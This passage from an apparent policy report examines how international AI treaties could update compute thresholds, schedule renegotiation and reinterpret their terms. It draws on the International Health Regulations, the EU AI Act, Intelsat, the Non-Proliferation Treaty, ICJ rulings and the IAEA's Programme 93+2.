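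The International Health Regulations, which set out how countries report and respond to outbreaks of disease, go further and apply one procedure to the whole text. A state or the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes a change, and the WHO sends it to all parties at least four months before its annual assembly. An adopted change binds every party that does not reject it in time or enter a reservation. In 2022 the assembly cut the time allowed from eighteen months to ten, but a few states refused the shorter period, so the deadline for refusing later changes now differs between countries.

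The assembly adopted a large set of changes by consensus in June 2024. The changes created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They also set up a committee of the parties to oversee the work and a mechanism to coordinate funding. Members could not have added institutions so easily under a treaty with a protected core.

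The United States had joined that consensus under its previous government. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected the amendments, arguing that governments had drafted them without enough public input and that they enlarged the WHO's role in emergencies. The WHO replied that it had gained no power to impose lockdowns or other measures on any country. The amendments took effect for most other countries in September 2025, while the older text continued to apply to the United States. Those countries can still benefit from better health reporting among themselves, but if AI thresholds were updated this way, a new limit could fail to apply to the country with the largest developers.

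### Thirty days of emergency power

The AI drafts give a technical body more initiative than any of these treaties do. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, test models and update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, and the two governments could recall her.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is ambiguous about whether ordinary changes need both governments' approval. Article III lets the director-general propose new thresholds and definitions, which suggests that both governments must approve them. Articles IV and XIV let the body modify thresholds itself, subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless one government vetoes it. The two readings would produce very different treaties because rival governments may often fail to respond, and their silence would block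 a change under the first reading but let it stand under the second.

The emergency rule is clearer. If delay poses a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If inspectors found that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could break into hospital networks, the director-general could lower the ban from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ that day, and companies everywhere would have to stop larger runs. If the developer's government thought the finding was wrong, or wanted its company to continue, it could withhold approval and restore the old limit a month later. The draft does not state whether the director-general could then issue the same order again. Allowing repeat orders would let her extend a change past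 thirty days without the council's approval, while forbidding them would let one government end the protection while the danger remained.

The version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website gives the director-general the same thirty days, but its Article III has a fifteen-member council confirm her decision instead. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could keep the lower limit in force even if the United States and China both objected. This rule would keep the threshold up to date more reliably, but the two governments would be less likely to sign a treaty that included it.

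Article XIII covers the evidence for changing a threshold. The technical body can test any model that a developer trains within the limits, to measure how capable a model can now be with the permitted amount of computation. It can also watch for new ways to make old models more capable, such as better prompts. The details stay secret by default, and the parties may receive only a summary, although the director-general can publish more if she thinks it necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A government would sometimes have to accept a burdensome new limit without seeing the full results that justify it.

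Evidence from tests on permitted models will probably favour lower thresholds. Such tests can show that training with 10²⁴ FLOP has become dangerous, but they cannot easily show that 10²⁵ FLOP is safe, because nobody is allowed to train a new model of that size. This suits MIRI, which wants a cautious treaty, but it might disappoint a government that expected the body to relax the rules as safety research improved.

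These technical powers could also extend international inspection from large data centres to many university laboratories and small firms. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Partly for that reason, the draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. If the director-general lowered the ban threshold tenfold, to 10²³, the same chips would reach it in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, she would also have to cut the size of an unmonitored cluster tenfold, to 1.6 chips, or about $50,000 worth of hardware. At a threefold efficiency gain each year, that tenfold cut would be needed in about two years, unless the treaty's research ban slowed progress.

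Lowering the monitoring threshold would shift authority between states as well. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run above that threshold needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, wherever it takes place. If the threshold fell from 10²² to 10²¹, laboratories in Brazil or India would need permission from two foreign governments for work they could previously do freely. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* is less strict, because a run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within thirty days, though the agency can extend the period.

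The body's power over research comes closest to lawmaking. It can redefine which AI research is forbidden, and every party must then ban and penalise that research at home. In most democracies only a legislature can create a serious crime, so many parliaments would want to confirm each new definition, which would slow down the quick procedure.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, gives a future agency an even larger decision. The agency would adjust both of his thresholds, which start at 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also end the ban above the upper threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence itself. That decision is hardly a technical one, and the agency would be judging its own work.

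### Delegated acts in the European Union

Binding EU law already includes a procedure of this kind. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. The same article requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as more efficient algorithms or chips. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council.

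Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. The delegated act takes effect if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so no single government can block a new threshold. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

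The EU treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission. The Commission could use a delegated act to lower the AI Act's training-compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ floating-point operations, but not to ban models above the threshold, because the Act only gives their developers extra duties. A company that thought the Commission had gone too far could ask the EU's courts to annul the delegated act.

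By late 2026 the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold. It may not have needed to, because Article 51 also lets it classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power would cover the efficient model in the hospital networks example without a rule change. It is probably the most useful feature for treaty drafters to copy, because it lets regulators deal with one dangerous model while the general threshold is still being debated.

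The European Commission's institutional setting would be hard to copy. The Commission answers to a parliament and works under a court that all 27 member states already accept, and the legislature can revoke the power it delegated. Scher and colleagues replace these checks with vetoes held by two governments.

### Rules inside the chips

A different approach would make some updates take effect automatically. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report for the British research agency ARIA, consider flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology that would add a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove how the chip had been used and restrict its future use. States could agree on a set of rules for the chips to enforce and update the rules much like other software.

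The paper considers requiring each update to be approved by a group of approvers or adopted by a supermajority of states. Each update would expire after a set time, so that nobody could keep running an old version indefinitely, and a baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback and protect basic rights. If this worked, states that lost a vote could not simply ignore the result, because the chips in their own data centres would apply it. The thirtieth state in the example would have to tamper with the hardware to escape a lower limit.

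That prospect would make states very careful about who designs the processor. One option in the paper is for two rival blocs to build a processor each, with the chip locking if the two processors' outputs differ. Presumably neither bloc could then change the rules alone, so the hardware would give each of them the familiar veto.

Software updates also do not settle which chips must carry the processor. An international body would have to draw the line between chips that matter for AI and those that do not. Aarne and Petrie accept that any such line will be imperfect, and argue that states should monitor and renegotiate it. They warn that someone could stockpile chips that are legally exempt from carrying the processor and build a powerful cluster from them. Such clusters become more dangerous as training becomes cheaper, and updates would not apply to them. The technology could automate changes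 to the rules for covered chips, but states would still have to negotiate to cover more chips.

### Changing the body's own powers

Sometimes a treaty body needs a power that it cannot get by changing an annex. In the hospital example, the inspectors had no right to enter the company's data centre. A lower threshold would have given them that right, but it would not help if the danger came from how companies used finished models. The inspectors would then need authority over a new activity, which requires a full amendment under most treaties.

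Article 95 of the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) offered a middle way. The treaty placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a High Authority independent of their governments. After a transitional period, the Community's institutions did not have to go back to national parliaments to adapt the rules for exercising the High Authority's powers. They could make such changes only if unforeseen difficulties arose in applying the treaty, or if fundamental economic or technical changes directly affected the common market in coal and steel.

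The High Authority and the Council of ministers had to propose the change jointly, and five of the six governments had to support it, so a change could bind a government that had opposed it. The proposal then went to the Community's Court, which could examine the facts as well as the law. The judges checked that the proposal met the conditions for a change, did not conflict with the basic aims and prohibitions in Articles 2 to 4 of the treaty, and did not disturb the balance of powers between the institutions. If they approved, the Community's parliamentary assembly could adopt the change by three-quarters of the votes cast, provided those votes came from two-thirds of its members.

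The Community tried the procedure on two subjects. In the late 1950s, cheap oil and falling demand were closing coal mines. The treaty let the High Authority help workers who lost their jobs because of new technology, but not those who lost them because the market had changed. The institutions proposed to extend the aid to the second group. The Court gave opinions in December 1959 and March 1960, and the second allowed the assembly to approve the change.

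The next proposal would have loosened the treaty's restrictions on cartels so that struggling coal producers could sell their output jointly. In December 1961 the Court found the proposal incompatible with the limits in Article 95, and it went no further. Article 4, which the procedure could not change, prohibited practices that shared out or exploited markets. The High Authority and at least five governments had wanted the change, so the Court's review was a real constraint. But the only change that succeeded let the High Authority give money to more workers. That success is weak evidence that states would accept the same procedure for a power to search data centres or halt training.

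With a similar clause, twenty-five of the thirty states could extend their inspectors' access after a fundamental technical change, but they could not change the treaty's purpose. The states would need judges they all trusted to decide, partly on secret evidence, whether such a change had happened. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no court, and its council settles disputes itself. A five-sixths majority on a two-member council would also require both members to agree, so the United States and China would each keep a veto over the inspectors' powers.

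## Signing a temporary agreement with a date to renegotiate

States can use vetoes and technical bodies to manage change in a treaty they mean to keep. They can also sign terms they expect to replace, and write the date of the next negotiation into the treaty.

### Why a temporary bargain is easier to sign

Suppose the thirty states in the earlier example are still negotiating their limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A government with a promising AI industry cannot tell whether the limit will cost its companies a little or shut them out of an enormous market. If the treaty is permanent, the government has to plan for something near the worst case, so it will demand a looser limit or a veto. Under a five-year treaty, the worst case would last only five years. A government that wanted a limit of 10²³ can also compromise more easily, because it can argue its case again with better evidence when the treaty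 expires.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms, which can delay the agreement. Delay is a problem for AI agreements because companies keep training larger models while diplomats negotiate.

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos formally modeled temporary agreements in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states agree to cooperate without knowing how the agreement will divide the gains. They learn this by living under it and can then renegotiate, though renegotiating uses up some of the gains. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by new talks. New talks are less useful when other events also change the states' fortunes, because the agreement's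 own effects are then harder to see.

Many things besides an AI treaty would affect how its members fare. If a country's AI industry falls behind in the three years after the country accepts a compute limit, the limit may be to blame, but the country may also have lost its best researchers or backed an approach that failed. If governments renegotiated after only one year, they would mostly be arguing about results that were due to luck.

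Koremenos later compared her theory with random samples of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) covers 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States that were more uncertain about an agreement's consequences were more likely to give it an end date. This is good evidence that negotiators think as the model assumes, but weaker evidence that temporary agreements work well, because the data describe how states designed their treaties and a researcher has to judge afterwards how uncertain the states were.

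### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for an interim agreement on a powerful new technology. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

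In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. Its government still wanted partners, to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War and because other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. It was also in a hurry, because the telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, mainly for rich countries, and new transatlantic cables due by 1966 could make satellites unprofitable.

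In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to lead the project. Within a month, American officials decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks, expecting them to demand one vote per country. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, which represented the United States and managed the system, had 61.0%. Forethought puts the figure at 60.1%, but the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 100% only if Comsat's is 61.0%. Later members could take at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 61.0%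 × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

The committee's members tried to decide unanimously and usually did. When they failed, a simple majority was enough for most matters, and the United States held a majority by itself. For fourteen listed matters, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% together, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee was still deadlocked after sixty days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries and without Europe.

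The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise of new ones. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. The permanent arrangements had to protect members' investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union and give every party a chance to influence general policy. Article XV kept the interim terms in force until the permanent arrangements took effect.

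### Why the United States gave up its majority

The conference opened in February 1969, and the talks took 27 months. The first head of the American delegation had thought one meeting would be enough, according to Abbott Washburn, who eventually succeeded him (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). By 1969 Intelsat had 69 members, and most of them wanted an international organisation instead of an American-run one.

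The American government had hoped to concede much less. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a government paper on its negotiating position, proposed to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and to give an annual assembly of members little importance. In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a compromise that settled many of the disputes, and the conference agreed on the final text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

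The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied votes on the new board to each member's use of the system and capped any governor's share at 40%. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. With 40%, the United States could still deny its opponents two-thirds of the votes, but to be sure of blocking a proposal, it now needed three other governors to withhold their support. Comsat continued to manage the system under a six-year contract, after which Intelsat's own staff took over.

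As Forethought explains, everyone at the 1964 talks expected the American lead in technology to shrink and Europe to bargain from a stronger position later. The American negotiators accepted losing some influence later in exchange for control at the start, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

By 1969 the United States had achieved most of what it wanted from its early control of Intelsat. It had got Intelsat to adopt geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design needed. This choice suited both developing countries and the American armed forces. The system reached every continent in time to broadcast the moon landing. Refusing to share power after that would have been risky, because the system needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic, and any member could leave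 with three months' notice.

Washburn thought Comsat's managers gave way because they saw that change was inevitable as membership grew. He was speaking fourteen years later to the company's own history project, so his account may be biased in Comsat's favor. Still, the six-year contract seems to have made the loss easier to accept.

The United States also kept a source of power that did not depend on its votes, because Europe had no launcher of its own for communications satellites until 1979. The United States had wanted a single global system, but it agreed that Intelsat's findings on proposed regional systems would be recommendations without sanctions. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, told Comsat's president how the United States could use Europe's dependence on American launches. It would promise in advance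 to launch a European satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly approved the project, and Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote against American opposition.

An AI leader might have less reason to make the same trade. The Americans of 1964 gave up future influence that they expected to lose anyway, but a country that used AI to speed up its AI research might expect its lead to grow. Critics doubt that such a country would renegotiate at all once it had highly capable AI. Early decisions could also harm the other parties more. Europe could accept an American choice of satellite orbit, but a decision about which goals to build into a very powerful AI system might be much harder to reverse.

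The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, and the machines for making them come from ASML in the Netherlands. In 1963 European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, then realised they lacked the technology. A threat to withhold chipmaking machines would be more believable. Forethought expects this stronger position would get the allies better terms but could slow the talks.

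The 1971 Intelsat agreement exempted satellites built solely for national security from its rules on separate systems, and armed forces built their own. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out some of the most dangerous systems. Intelsat also offered its members a service and a return on their investment, while members of a treaty that only limits training would benefit mainly from the limits on other members.

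### MacAskill's proposal for AGI

MacAskill's own plan offers members more, because they would build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls his view tentative and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

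The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the organisation and invite others to join. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need its approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold the organisation could change. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that complied with the rules, and the organisation would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, including amendments, would need two-thirds.

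The appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty that is explicitly an interim arrangement. The parties would make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If a developer built AGI in 2030, the parties would have until 2035. If nobody had built it by 2040, the deadline would be 2045.

The draft does not specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline or how they would vote on the new terms. If they used the rule for amendments, the United States could block anything, because the other voters would have at most 48%. It might even be able to pass changes alone if companies bought the entire 23%, because only the other 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be about 67.5% of those. MacAskill's summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but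 the draft treaty omits that condition.

Intelsat's members wrote more protection into Article IX, which fixed a reporting date, a conference and some conditions on the result. MacAskill relies more on physical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting the whole would require two-thirds of the founders. If these safeguards worked, they would probably do more than the voting rules to make an unwilling United States renegotiate.

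The AGI trigger is another weak point. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether a system counted as AGI, but the draft does not specify who would appoint its members. A country with 52% of the votes would have a reason to prefer experts who were slow to call a system AGI.

### How long an interim treaty should last

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the best interval between renegotiations depends on the speed of change. Suppose the treaty's terms suit the parties perfectly at signing, but the terms they would choose then drift at random. The drift adds variance s² each year, so the expected squared gap between the signed terms and the preferred ones is s²t after t years. If the loss at any moment equals the squared gap, the expected loss over an interval of T years is s²T²/2. Each renegotiation closes the gap completely but adds a loss of k.

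The average yearly cost is therefore s²T/2 + k/T, which is lowest when T = √(2k/s²). If s² is 1 and k is 8, the parties should renegotiate every four years, at an average cost of 4 a year. If the variance is four times as large, the best interval halves to two years, but the average cost still doubles to 8. Renegotiating more often can't bring it back down to 4 unless the parties also cut the cost of each renegotiation, in this case from 8 to 2 with talks every year.

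By this reasoning, the five years MacAskill allows after AGI seem long. He considers the possibility that algorithms then become a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year. If AGI raised the variance a hundredfold, the best interval would shrink tenfold, from five years to six months. But Intelsat's members needed 27 months for one round of talks.

The formula leaves out some reasons for waiting. It assumes that every negotiation succeeds and that the parties immediately know which terms suit them. In Koremenos's model they have to learn this from noisy experience, and the first months after AGI might be too confusing for them to learn much. The formula also treats change as random. When change follows a steady trend, such as training efficiency tripling each year, a technical body can adjust the threshold, so there is little need for a diplomatic conference. Governments would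 do better to save their scheduled talks for votes, membership and the right to develop AI.

### The 25-year test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a much longer trial period. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany, which had nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, resisted a permanent commitment. As a compromise, Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, when a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Koremenos uses the treaty as the main case study for her model.

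The conference met in New York in 1995. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable periods of 25 years, but a clear majority supported an indefinite extension, and the parties adopted it without a vote. They also agreed on a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The principles included a goal of completing a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. States completed the treaty on time, but it has never entered into force.

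The 25-year term of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked well for getting hesitant states to sign. Governments that had refused a permanent treaty in the 1960s accepted one after seeing it operate, without having to ratify it again. But the 1995 conference could change only how long the treaty lasted. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their special status, and the other parties lost the one date on which they could threaten to let the treaty end. Several later review conferences, including those of 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document.

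The non-nuclear states' threat to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse was never very strong, because most of them would have been less safe if their neighbours had been free to build bombs. A deadline helps a party only if it can bear the consequences of failure better than the others, or if the others need its cooperation. Intelsat's smaller members had leverage because they had the ground stations, but most non-nuclear states had little that the nuclear powers needed. In an AI treaty, the Netherlands would probably gain more from a deadline than a country with no part in the chip supply chain. States without such leverage should insist at the start on a series of fixed terms and on a conference that can rewrite the voting rules.

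### Preparing for the date

A known end date also gives the parties something to prepare for. If the thirty states' limit lapsed after five years, a company could spend the fourth year building a huge data centre, then start a training run that the treaty had forbidden as soon as it ended. Its competitors would see the construction and start building too, so the race could begin while the treaty was still in force.

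Something similar happened with battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited them to 35,000 tons and let members leave from the end of 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It had already begun designing the Yamato class, which was far above the limit, and it started building the first ship in 1937.

The best answer is to renegotiate on a fixed date but keep the existing limits in force until new ones replace them, as happened with Intelsat's interim terms. The company with the huge data centre would then still be unable to use it for a larger run. Drafters have to write this rule into the treaty, because limits can otherwise lapse, as they did when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Inspectors who counted chips and visited data centres throughout a short term, such as the five years in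 Lennart Finke's proposed agreement, could also report a build-up long before the term ended.

Keeping the old terms in force also gives whoever benefits from them a reason to stall. The United States kept its majority in Intelsat for three years past the target date, and AI can change a great deal in three years.

The parties would still compete for a strong position in the next round of talks. Before the Intelsat conference, this was fairly harmless, because a European government that invested in its own space industry threatened nobody. Before an AI conference, governments might buy chips, recruit researchers and pursue better training methods in secret. Inspectors could restrict the chips, but they would have trouble finding the research. If an event such as the arrival of AGI triggered the talks, instead of a fixed date, the parties would find it harder to plan for them, but the developers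 closest to AGI would have an advantage because they would see it coming first.

States could reduce this competition by agreeing on the later division at the start. They might, for example, give the leading country 60% of the votes for five years and 40% after that, whatever happened to its lead. States would then gain less from a build-up before the conference. But the leading country would have to accept the 40% before it knew what AI could do, which a temporary treaty was supposed to avoid.

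## Reinterpreting the text without amending it

Until the next round of talks, officials have to apply the treaty's existing words to new AI. Someone must decide, for example, whether "training" covers a technique that nobody had thought of when the states signed. If it does, the treaty already governs the technique, and the parties do not need to amend it.

Reinterpretation is the easiest way to keep a treaty current. No parliament has to ratify anything, and every party stays under the same text, whereas amendments left the members of the Stockholm Convention with different lists of chemicals. It can also be more faithful to the original bargain. Governments that put a general word into a treaty meant to last for decades know the world will change, and they would get less than they agreed to if the word covered only the technology of the year they signed. Yacouba Cissé, a member of the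 International Law Commission, described later agreements and practice as an expression of international law's ability to adapt to states' needs.

Lawyers can justify a new reading of a treaty by pointing to the present meaning of its words, what the parties have done since signing it, or the tasks it gives to an international body.

### General words in a lasting treaty

Evolutive interpretation means reading a treaty's words according to their present meaning and circumstances. The leading case concerns tourism on the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only boats carrying goods, because in 1858 "commerce" did not include services and nobody was taking tourists along the river.

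In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, interpreters should presume that the parties intended its meaning to evolve. "Commerce" was a generic term in such a treaty, so the Court held that Costa Rican boats may carry paying tourists.

Costa Rica wanted a broader reading, in which commerce included any dealings between people, even officials' visits to riverside villages. The judges replied that nearly every trip would then qualify and the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have almost no effect. They held that the right did not cover police boats or free public services. They did let villagers use the river to reach schools and doctors, but they inferred this from the treaty as a whole, since the states that drew the border along the bank could hardly have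 meant to cut off the people living there.

Nicaragua had also argued that the right should be read narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The judges rejected this argument, so a government in an AI treaty could not insist that every doubt about the text be resolved in favour of its own companies. They also applied the Vienna Convention's rules as customary law, although Nicaragua had never joined the convention. The same reasoning would cover the United States, which is also not a party.

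The presumption has limits. The International Court of Justice cited earlier cases in which it had kept a term's original meaning, including one about the "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 border agreement. A compute threshold is even less open to reinterpretation, because 10²⁵ cannot come to mean 10²³. Bjorge (2011), in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights*, pointed out that before 2009 lawyers mainly associated evolutive interpretation with human rights treaties. His example was the European Convention on Human Rights, which, unlike most arms control treaties, has its own court to decide how far a word's meaning has changed.

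### What the parties do after signing

Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. The best-known example is the veto in the UN Security Council. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for any decision that is not procedural. From its early years, the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, although a literal reading of Article 27 would block them.

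The UN Security Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. South Africa challenged this practice after the Council asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's presence in Namibia, because two permanent members had abstained on the request. In its 1971 opinion, the court upheld the practice, which had changed how the veto works without an amendment to that effect. The Council had followed it consistently for many years, UN members had generally accepted it, and it had continued after governments amended Article 27 in 1965.

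That precedent is encouraging for an AI treaty run by rivals, but the change suited all five veto holders. Each could let a resolution pass without endorsing it and could still veto one by voting no.

The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains thirteen conclusions that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018. The parties' later practice carries more weight in interpreting a treaty if it is clear, specific and repeated. The parties must share an understanding of the treaty that they know about and accept. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, but interpreters should not presume that a state accepts an expert body's reading because it said nothing. If the technical body of an AI treaty announced that "training" included a new method, governments would therefore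 not be bound just because they stayed silent, unless the treaty gave the body's readings more force.

A conference of the parties can also settle what a treaty term means by consensus, which avoids a formal amendment and its ratification, but a majority cannot do so if any party dissents. When Australia challenged Japan's whaling programme, the International Court of Justice declined in 2014 to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreed interpretations, because Japan and some other parties had not supported them. In the running example, if twenty-nine states declared that the ban on "training" covers a new technique and the thirtieth dissented, the declaration would not count as an agreed interpretation.

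Under the conclusions, interpreters also presume that parties who adopt a practice mean to interpret the treaty rather than amend it, and states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice alone. The Commission had proposed such a power in its 1966 draft, but governments deleted the article at the conference that produced the Vienna Convention. The distinction between interpretation and amendment is still unclear. In the river case, the judges wrote that later practice can lead to a departure from the original intent through tacit agreement, which sounds very much like amendment.

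### Powers that a body's tasks require

Implied powers are those a body has because its stated tasks require them, even though the treaty does not mention them. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation, but its Charter did not mention a power to bring claims against states. In its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the UN had this power because it sent its agents into danger, and they could not work independently unless they could rely on its protection. Judge Green Hackworth objected that implied powers should come only from powers that states had expressly granted.

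The court was stricter with the World Health Organization. In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health. Three years later the court refused to answer. The WHO could prepare for those effects and treat victims whether or not the use was lawful, so it did not need a ruling to do its job. Governments had also given questions of arms and force to other parts of the UN. On the same day, the court accepted a similar question from the General Assembly.

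Suppose the thirty states' inspectorate has the task of finding training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could plausibly claim an implied power to request a data centre's electricity records, because it might not find hidden runs without them. It could hardly claim a power to switch off a finished model that companies were using dangerously, however urgent that became, because that is a different task from finding training runs.

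Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly allows the EU to act where the treaties have not given it the power, if the action is necessary to reach one of the EU's objectives and falls within its existing policies. The Commission proposes a measure, the European Parliament must consent, and the member states' ministers must agree unanimously. The European Economic Community used an earlier version of this article to adopt its 1979 law on protecting wild birds, eight years before its treaty had a chapter on the environment.

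In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Community could not use what is now Article 352 to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because a change of that constitutional importance needed a treaty amendment. Governments have also grown more cautious. Germany's constitutional court now requires parliament to pass a law before the German minister may vote for a measure under Article 352.

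With a similar clause, the parties to an AI treaty could respond to a new danger without ratifying an amendment, provided that every government agreed. The measures they could adopt would depend on how the drafters stated the treaty's objectives. The clause would allow few new measures if the aim were to limit large training runs, but it could justify almost any control on computing if the aim were to prevent superintelligence.

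### How the IAEA sorted its new powers

The fullest test of reinterpretation in arms control began in Iraq. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections under agreements with the IAEA. The standard agreement, from the early 1970s, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors checked only the material the state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors under a Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been inspecting regularly.

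The IAEA's board began by interpreting the existing agreements more broadly. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked states to send the agency the designs for new nuclear facilities when they decided to build them. Until then, states had usually sent the designs about six months before nuclear material arrived.

The agency soon tried to use the power it had reaffirmed. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea because it suspected that the government had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Although the agency's legal reading was sound, North Korea refused the inspection and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty.

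Later in 1993 the agency started a wider review, known as Programme 93+2 because it was due to report in two years. Agency staff sorted the proposed measures by the legal authority each required. Inspectors already had the authority to take swabs for traces of nuclear material in places they were entitled to enter, arrive unannounced at some facilities and monitor equipment remotely. The agency began to introduce these measures in 1995.

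Other measures needed new consent from the states. The agency wanted information about uranium mines, research that used no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, as well as access to places where there might be no nuclear material. In May 1997 the board approved a new instrument for these powers, the Model Additional Protocol, but each state had to conclude its own version.

The staff made a sensible distinction. The old agreements were about nuclear material, so using a better method to look for it in a room that inspectors could enter was still part of the agreed task, but visiting a workshop that had never held any was a new task. An AI inspectorate could use the same test. It would probably have the authority to use new software to detect a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre, but it would need a new agreement to conduct interviews at a software company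 with no large cluster.

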